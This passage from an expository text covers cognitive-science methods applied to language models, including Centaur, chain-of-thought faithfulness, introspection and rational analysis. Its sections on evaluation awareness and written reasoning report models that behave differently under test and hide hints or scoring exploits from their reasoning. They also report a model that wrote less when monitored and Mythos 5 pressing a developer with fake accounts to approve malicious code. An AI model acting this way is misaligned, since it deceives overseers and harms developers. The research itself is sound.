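where the sums run over all pairs. Suppose people give red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red a dissimilarity of 1, and give red and green, and yellow and blue, a dissimilarity of 1.4. Placing the four colours one unit apart on a line puts red and blue three units apart, although people judged them to be as close as any other neighbours. At the corners of a square, all six distances fit almost perfectly. With more colours, the square becomes the familiar colour wheel. Extra dimensions can always reduce the stress, so researchers usually stop adding them when the improvement becomes small.

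The same procedure works on a language model, which can be prompted to rate the similarity of pairs of colours or notes. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-3's similarity ratings for musical notes fell as the interval between them grew but rose again at an octave. The best map was shaped like a spiral staircase, with notes an octave apart directly above one another, as it is for people. GPT-4's ratings of colours and of consonants also produced maps like those of people. These models had learned almost entirely from text, so language must contain much information about how colours and sounds relate. But people have also written about colour wheels and octaves, and a model could draw on those descriptions without arranging its own representations in a circle or a spiral.

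Even for people, a map that represents similarity as distance can fit most of their judgements and still misdescribe how they make them. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break the rules of distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in politics. If similarity were distance, Jamaica would also have to be fairly close to the Soviet Union, but the two were not similar.

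Indirect measures are especially useful when a subject has a reason to avoid answering directly. When researchers asked GPT-4 whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotyping. They then adapted a word-association test from social psychology and asked the model to match words with the names "Julia" and "Ben". It often matched Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". Ku and colleagues add that such associations affect the model's later decisions.

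### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a subject does on a particular occasion. A child who knows the answer may fail a test by misunderstanding the question, and a language model with the relevant ability may fail because of the wording or because the right answer is improbable text. A subject can also pass a test without having the ability it was designed to measure.

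False-belief tests have produced both kinds of dispute. In the standard version, a child watches a character put an object in one place. Someone moves it while the character is away, and the child has to predict where the character will look for it. Children start to pass between the ages of four and six. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews attempts to test models this way. GPT-4 matched people on published versions, but those were probably in its training data. Michal Kosinski therefore used 40 new tests, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. On another new set, which covered a wider range of social reasoning, it scored about ten percentage points below people.

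Tomer Ullman then changed the tests so that the belief was no longer false. In one of the original tests, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests and failed the altered ones, perhaps because it had learned the usual story. But when Pi and colleagues stated that a transparent bag lets the character see what is in it, models often gave the right answer. Many of the errors may therefore have come from failing to infer what the character could see, rather than from failing to reason about beliefs.

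The models in these studies are now old, but the experimental lesson still applies. Researchers can infer little from a model's success on a familiar test until it also passes versions it could not have seen, or from its failure until they have ruled out other obstacles.

### When the subject suspects a test

People who guess the purpose of an experiment may behave as they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics", and often disguise what they are studying to avoid them. Language models raise a similar problem. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. The model's activations therefore contained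 information about whether a prompt was a test, though a probe cannot show whether the model used it.

Newer models often consider in their written reasoning whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. According to a Chinese news site's account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs of one test. This figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested or acted differently as a result.

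In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes an Anthropic measure that comes closer to capturing how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model is treating a situation as a test. A judge then scores, out of 10, how clearly those signs connect to a choice the model makes. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

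That estimate would help settle an existing disagreement. During an AISI test, an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Researchers cannot decide between these explanations by observing more tests of the same kind, but they might by intervening on the models. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activation patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

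### Centaur, a model fitted to 160 experiments

A psychological model usually covers one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, predicts how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict behaviour in many tasks with one model.

The researchers assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote every experiment as text, with the instructions followed by what each participant saw and chose on each trial. They then took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and added 0.15 per cent more weights. They trained only the new weights to predict the participants' choices, which took about five days on one graphics chip.

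Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for the actual choice, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

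They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task in which people choose between two slot machines. The last used logic questions based on a law school admission test.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
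| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Training on Psych-101 helped in every case, but the last row is less impressive than it looks. If the logic questions had five possible answers, as is usual in that admission test, giving each a 20 per cent probability would have scored 1.61.

In all these tests, Centaur could see a participant's earlier choices. A harder test lets it make its own choices and feeds them back in. Binz and colleagues did this with the two-step task, which distinguishes two ways of learning. In one version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one, and the participant may find treasure on arrival. Suppose a ship makes the rare journey and the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner, who repeats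 what worked, will pick the same ship again. A model-based learner, who takes the usual routes into account, will pick the other ship because it normally flies to that planet. Some people are model-free, some are model-based and some are in between, and Centaur's simulated runs showed the same range.

The researchers also predicted how long people took to respond. They assumed that people respond more slowly when several choices are almost equally likely, and used each model's probabilities to measure how evenly likely the choices were. Across nearly four million response times, predictions based on Centaur accounted for 58 per cent of the variation, compared with 38 per cent for those based on the specialised models.

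### What Centaur's critics tested

A model can predict a person's next choice well from their earlier choices, without using the task, because people tend to repeat themselves or alternate. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated task information from choice history. Centaur still beat the specialised models when they gave it no task, but it did worse than expected on other tasks when they removed the choice history.

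Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks on which it had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they deleted everything except the participant's choices. In a third they replaced the instructions with an instruction to answer "J" every time, whatever the rest of the text contained. Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it did so on two. It did best with the original text in every comparison, so the context mattered. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues.

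The condition that left only the choices provides the strongest evidence, because nothing in the text described a task. The results with misleading instructions, which said to press J every time, are harder to interpret. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the record showed that the participant did not always press J. A person asked to continue that record might also ignore the instructions.

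Other critics tested whether Centaur had human limits. Cathleen O'Grady's news report for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. In a memory task, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. In a reaction-time task, a prompt could make it respond in one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such results to the model's lack of basic human constraints. It also argues that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, because a model can fit the data well on average but fail to reproduce the specific effects that experiments were designed to reveal.

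Some objections would remain even if Centaur passed every test. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could fit almost any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of strategies on the two-step task but has no explicit mechanism for the planning that the model-based strategy is supposed to involve. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately from a false theory of how they move. They still see a use for the models, because if researchers can find out how a model makes its predictions, they can test whether people do the same thing.

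Binz's main defence, which The New York Times (2025) reported when the paper came out, is an experiment in which people predicted the moves of players in simple games. People could predict human players but struggled with an artificial player whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64 per cent accuracy for human players and 35 per cent for artificial ones. Binz argued that it must have learned something important about human cognition. This counts against the idea that Centaur would fit any data equally well. But it doesn't address the tests with missing instructions, because a model trained on millions of human choices could also learn shortcuts that work only for people.

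A better answer to the complaint about explanation is to use Centaur as a tool. In the *Nature* version, Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In these cases, people had sometimes followed the most reliable expert even when the count favoured the other product. A revised formula that mixed the two rules fitted about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to read. The researchers used Centaur's predictions to see how much of people's behaviour remained to be explained, and the formula to explain it.

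### Small networks and readable programs

Other researchers build models that people can understand from the start. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people. A recurrent network carries its activations from one trial to the next, so it can keep a record of past rewards. Across six reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted choices better than standard psychological models and as well as much larger networks.

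A standard model keeps a value Q for each option and updates it by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If Q is 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.2, the new value is 0.6. A researcher can plot how much Q changes after a reward against the value it had before. For the standard model, the result is always a straight line, because Q moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1.

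A network with one unit allows the same kind of plot, with the unit's state representing the current preference between two options. If the plot is curved, the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is. Ji-An and colleagues found learning rates that varied in this way, and also found that the tendency to repeat a choice depended on the network's current state. Researchers had not built either feature into the model. With two units the plot becomes a field of arrows, and with four it is difficult to read.

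Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, searched for programs that predict the choices people and animals make. They started with a simple program that updates its variables after each trial and outputs the probability of each choice. A language model proposed changes to the code. The researchers' software fitted each new program's numerical settings to the data, scored its predictions and kept the best programs as starting points for the next round. The search used data from people, rats and fruit flies learning which options gave rewards. For each species, it found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing models.

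Each line of such a program is a hypothesis that a researcher can remove or test in a new experiment. This is a clear advantage over Centaur, but the range is much narrower. Both studies dealt with repeated choices for reward, and neither method would obviously work for conversation or problem-solving. A readable program may also describe the wrong process. Two programs can make the same predictions, as happened with the models of medical diagnosis that Cooper and Peebles described, and a search that rewards only prediction won't favour the one that matches what the animal does.

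### Asking people why they did something

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say how they made a choice, although asking them is the most direct way to find out. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

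Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by using general beliefs about what causes what. To test this, they asked other people to guess how a situation would affect someone, and the guesses resembled the explanations of people who had been in it. If an outsider can give the same explanation, the person who acted does not seem to be drawing on inside information.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that reports can be good evidence if researchers ask people for information they are attending to at the time. Someone solving a puzzle can say "now I'm moving the small disc" with little effect on how they solve it, though speaking may slow them down. Explaining why they moved it takes extra thinking, which can change how they solve the puzzle. If asked later, they may have forgotten what they were thinking and have to guess.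 The shoppers had to name a cause they had probably never attended to, so their failure does not show that reports of attended thoughts are unreliable.

Later evidence supports this distinction. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, but having to explain themselves changed their performance. This shows that thinking aloud can leave a process undisturbed, but the report may still be incomplete, because people cannot report steps that never reach their attention.

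### Whether written reasoning shows what a model used

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer, which resembles thinking aloud. This text is more closely tied to the process that produces the answer than human speech is, because the model receives its own words as input and can build on them. But each word also depends on much computation that never appears as text.

Researchers test such reasoning much as Nisbett and Wilson tested the shoppers, by adding an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage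 points. The models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned these influences and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

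A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these numbers may exaggerate how much is missing from the written reasoning on hard problems. But AISI's 2026 results suggest that models' need to write out their reasoning on hard problems is weakening. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for harmful actions that require long reasoning.

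Written reasons can also be poor even when they are about the right subject. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with the fake accounts in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Neither Mythos 5's reasoning nor its answers reliably predicted what it would do, so they advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

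### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model's report about itself could come from general knowledge, like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave. One way to test this is to compare the model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models to predict those answers from the same record. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted a property of its own answers 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, did so for Llama's answers 31.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that Llama had some information about itself that was not in the training record. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a longer text.

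Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested reports about internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The difficulty with such reports is usually the lack of ground truth, so Lindsey created a state whose content was already known:

1. Record the model's activations on a prompt about one word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept.
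2. Add this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. Repeat the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model reported nothing when the pattern was too weak, and its output became confused when the pattern was too strong. In the successful trials, it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from noticing that it had started writing about bread, for example. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes".

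In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, which is a limited kind of self-knowledge. But the reasons it invented were false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

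Lindsey does not conclude that models are conscious, and the experiments cannot show that a model's other statements about itself are accurate. Even under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 missed about four injections in five, so a model's failure to report an influence is very weak evidence that there was none.

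## Explaining behaviour from the problem being solved

The methods described so far begin with a system's parts or with its behaviour. Rational analysis begins with the problem a system faces, works out the best solution and predicts that the system will behave accordingly, which places it at Marr's computational level. The psychologist John Anderson set out the method in 1990. Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, applied it to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. It has six steps:

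1. State precisely what the system's goal is.
2. Describe the environment in mathematical terms.
3. Assume as few limits on computation as possible.
4. Work out the behaviour that best achieves the goal under these assumptions.
5. Compare it with what people or animals do.
6. If the prediction is wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson knew that evolution often falls short of the best design. He treated optimality as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it predicts behaviour.

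Forgetting is one example. If the goal of memory is to retrieve facts that are likely to be needed, a fact should become harder to recall as the chance of needing it falls. Anderson and Lael Schooler tested this in 1991 by counting words in New York Times headlines. The longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and this decline followed much the same curve as human forgetting.

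The goal in step 1 is not always obvious. In a well-known reasoning puzzle, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and say which they would turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but many people choose the A and the 2. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford proposed that people are trying to learn whether such a rule holds in general. Someone who wonders whether a mushroom makes people ill should ask those who ate it and those who are ill. Asking healthy people would mostly waste time, because few of them will have eaten it. Choosing the A and the 2 is sensible for the same reason if As and 2s are rare. Their paper *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* contrasts this approach with traditional cognitive science, in which the mind can look like an arbitrary set of mechanisms with arbitrary limits.

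### Guessing a total from what has happened so far

Suppose a film has taken $40 million so far and someone has to guess its final total. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 students questions like this. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, such as films, poems or life spans.

Let t be the amount so far and T the total. Bayes' rule gives

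p(T | t) ∝ p(t | T) × p(T),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, describes how common totals of each size are. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability of finding the film at t if its total will be T. If we are equally likely to come across it at any point, the likelihood is 1/T for every t up to T.

Film takings roughly follow a power law, p(T) ∝ T^(−g), in which most totals are small and a few are enormous. The best guess then takes four steps:

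1. Multiply the prior by the likelihood. This gives p(T | t) ∝ T^(−g−1) for totals of at least t, and zero for smaller ones.
2. Scale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives p(T | t) = g × t^g / T^(g+1).
3. Add up the probability of all totals above some guess m. The answer is (t/m)^g.
4. Choose m so that the true total is equally likely to be above or below it. Setting (t/m)^g = 1/2 gives m = 2^(1/g) × t.

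When g = 1, the best guess is 2t. A larger g makes huge totals rarer and the multiple of t smaller. For real films the multiple was about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million so far should end with about $60 million.

Multiplying gives absurd predictions for life spans, such as that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With this prior, the best guess for total life span is in the seventies for a man of 18 or 39, about 85 for a man of 75, and about 101 for a man of 96. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also used a third kind of prior, the Erlang distribution, p(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/b), which has a single peak and a tail that falls off quickly.

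| Prior | Best guess | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Multiply t by 2^(1/g) | Film takings, lengths of poems |
| Bell curve | Near the average at first, later a little above t | Life spans, running times of films |
| Erlang | Add b × ln 2 to t | Terms in the US House of Representatives, pharaohs' reigns |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from public records, including the box-office takings of 5,302 films, and did not adjust them to fit the students' answers. They dropped a question about marriages because 52 per cent of the students answered "forever". On five topics, the students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the best possible guesses, and their guesses about cake baking times were close even though those times follow no simple curve. A person who applied one rule to everything, such as always doubling the number given, would not have produced this pattern.

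Students' guesses about pharaohs had the right form but were too high. Based on historical records, they should have added about six and a half years to the reign so far. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, the median answer was 30 years, which would mean adding about twelve. Predictions based on that answer closely matched the original guesses, so the students seem to have reasoned well from a wrong belief about how long pharaohs reigned.

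The same mathematics can recover a prior from people's guesses. Nobody was sure how telephone waiting times are distributed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted a curve to people's guesses and found a power law with g = 2.43. Ku and colleagues describe later work that recovered GPT-4's implicit priors in this way.

All of these results are medians over many people, and a median can be accurate even when most individual answers are not. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a 2008 reply with the same main title, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei supposed that each person remembers only two examples of each kind of event. Averaged over a group, this model also reproduced the data. Griffiths and two colleagues later tested the two accounts by using each person's answer to generate that person's next question. Over many rounds, the answers come to depend on what the person already believes about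 the distribution. People's answers reflected more knowledge than a few remembered examples would provide.

### When thinking has a cost

Finding the best answer may take more time or memory than a person has. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) therefore looks for the best way of using limited resources. The researcher lists the procedures a mind could plausibly use and finds the one that maximises

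expected benefit − expected cost of computing.

Suppose someone has to choose between two routes and can imagine making the journey. Each imagined journey points to the better route 70 per cent of the time. The majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 84 per cent. If a right choice earns 100 points and each imagined journey loses 3, the expected scores for one, three and five journeys are 67, 69.4 and 68.7, so the person should stop after three. If each loses 5, the person should stop after one. They will then be wrong 30 per cent of the time, but nobody with the same limits could score higher on average.

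This approach predicts some familiar biases. People's estimates of numbers tend to stay too close to their first guess, which psychologists call anchoring. If people stop adjusting a guess once improving it is no longer worth the extra time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for mistakes is higher. Lieder and colleagues varied the two penalties separately in a pair of experiments in 2018, and both predictions were correct.

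But the researcher now has to choose the procedures and their costs as well as the goal and the environment. A poor fit might mean that people are irrational or that the assumed costs were wrong. The anchoring experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers set the costs themselves and predicted only the direction in which behaviour would change.

### What next-word training predicts

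A language model's main training objective is public, so step 1 involves much less guesswork. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied Anderson's scheme to language models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is internet text, and the computational limits are those of a transformer.

They began with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct reading, so it should not matter whether that reading is a likely sentence. But Bayes' rule gives

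P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output),

and a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some probability to wrong readings. In one test, the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model treats the coded letters as 20 times more likely to stand for "owl" than for "own", but treats "own" as 1,000 times more likely to end that sentence. "Own" then wins by 50 to 1. A perfect decoder would give "own" no chance of producing those letters, and the probability of the sentence would make no difference. GPT-4 answered "own".

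McCoy and colleagues predicted from this analysis that models would do better when the right answer is likely text and when the task is common on the internet. They also predicted that the probability of the input would matter less, because models can often handle new inputs that resemble old ones. They tested five models on 11 tasks. The results below are for GPT-4 and come from Ku and colleagues and from an earlier version of the study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023).

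| Task | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely word sequence) |
| Count letters | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely word sequence) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Form acronyms | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
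| Give a birthday | 99% (famous person) | 23% (obscure person) |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often. This suggests that reverse order isn't harder in itself. On ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent with the three most common shifts and below 3 per cent with all the others. When it failed, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be", as a model would if it couldn't decode the message and produced likely text instead. The probability of the input mattered little except in the birthday task, where the researchers had expected it to matter because a model can't work out a birthday from a name.

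### What remains in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering, did much better than GPT-4. But when McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the cipher test with o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, its accuracy still fell from 92 per cent on the most likely answers to 47 per cent on the least likely, a slightly larger drop in percentage points than GPT-4's. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely text.

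o1 did barely better on common tasks than on rare ones, and it formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9 per cent accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference. When they made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

In one trial in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but kept questioning its answer because the decoded text "does not make sense in English". Reasoning allowed the model to overcome its bias toward likely text, but the bias was still visible in what it wrote.

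Counting provides the best evidence about newer models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in increasingly long lists. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317 items, so the old gap between 29 and 30 has gone. Across all the models, the typical limit was about 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond its limit, a model's accuracy collapsed, and many wrong answers were round numbers regardless of the true count. This fits the Bayesian account, because a bias towards common answers should have the most effect when a model can no longer count accurately.

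Other errors do not fit so well. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words, so the cause was not a preference for certain digits in the final answer.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. But *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) finds that reasoning improves counting in long texts. The two results may be compatible, because a model that writes down a running total for a list of identical items has no landmark to show where in the list that total belongs.

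The frequency of numbers in text also fails to explain why models differ. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven older models with public weights the same lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, one of Alibaba's Qwen models counted lists of 10 correctly every time but lists of 11 only 5 per cent of the time, much like GPT-4 with 30 and 29. Several models often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Meta's Llama counted too low, while OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured a few middling numbers. If frequency were the whole cause, models trained on broadly similar web text should favour the same numbers. The researchers also checked how often numbers appeared in a sample of OLMo's training data and could not trace the answers it favoured to those frequencies.

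### Coherence of probability judgements

Rational analysis can also use rules that any ideal reasoner would follow, such as the rule that the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. Someone who gives each a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens and 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they will spend £1.20 and get back £1 either way.

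Another rule is that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The probability of rain plus the probability of wind, minus the probability of both, must equal the probability of at least one. If a model gives 0.6 for rain, 0.5 for wind and 0.4 for both, it should give 0.7 for at least one. If it gives 0.8, the four answers cannot all be right. A researcher can detect this inconsistency without knowing anything about the weather. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers broke such rules systematically, in ways that resembled people's mistakes.

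When researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 to estimate the probability of the same event, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's do. One explanation is that people imagine a few cases and report the proportion in which the event occurs. With ten imagined cases, the standard deviation of the estimates would be about 0.16 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.09 for a probability of 0.1. But answers near 0 or 1 have little room to vary, so other processes would produce the same pattern. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 judges probabilities as people do.

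Later results are mixed. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that larger models handled simple probability distributions well but did worse on conditional ones, such as the chance of rain given wind. Superficial changes to the outcomes also affected the models' performance. In *Certain but not Probable* (2025), models always gave a valid answer in settings with known odds, such as rolling a die, but the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers never matched those odds.

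Models trained to give probabilities for decisions do better. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested a family of such models by removing a piece of supporting evidence from the prompt. The probability of the supported answer fell in 90 to 97 per cent of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average, while irrelevant changes moved it by less than 0.015. The larger models were also more consistent across related versions of a question.

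Coherence matters most when probabilities guide choices. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which models chose between gambles. The models almost always picked the gamble with the highest expected value when they wrote out their reasoning, but sometimes ignored the probabilities when they didn't. They also expected people to choose much more rationally than people do.

### Whether the method can fit anything

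In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that many Bayesian models explain too little about mechanisms and that much of their success comes from the researcher's assumptions. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a related complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), that a researcher whose model fails can change the goal, the prior or the likelihood until the model fits the data.

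The prediction problem shows how easy this can be. If people always guess some multiple of t, a power-law prior with g = ln 2 / ln(multiple) will make their guesses look optimal. Guessing 3t requires g = 0.63, and guessing 1.1t requires g = 7.3. The model could still be refuted if people's guesses fell as t rose, because a larger t never lowers the best guess under any prior. But this is a weak test, and fitting a power law to the waiting-time answers could not show that those answers were optimal.

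Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the other topics, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from records that existed before anyone answered a question. They explained the pharaoh guesses after the fact, but supported the explanation by asking a separate group about typical reigns. The explanation of the card puzzle is more open to the criticism, because psychologists already knew which cards people chose when Chater and Oaksford proposed a goal that made the choice sensible. Their proposal needs support from new experiments, such as ones that vary how rare the As and 2s are.

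McCoy and colleagues had even less freedom to choose the problem, because engineers had already chosen the training objective. Some of their predictions partly failed. For example, GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although letters are more common in text. The harder tests they later used for o1 could also have counted against the theory, since o1 could have sorted the harder lists equally well in both directions. A sceptic might still say that they rescued the theory by making the tests harder, but the theory already included the claim that probability matters when a model is unsure.

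Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with other explanations that fit equally well, and this complaint is harder to answer. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the statistics of text would probably favour likely outputs, so their results do not show that next-word prediction specifically is the cause. The results also do not show where in the network the error arises.

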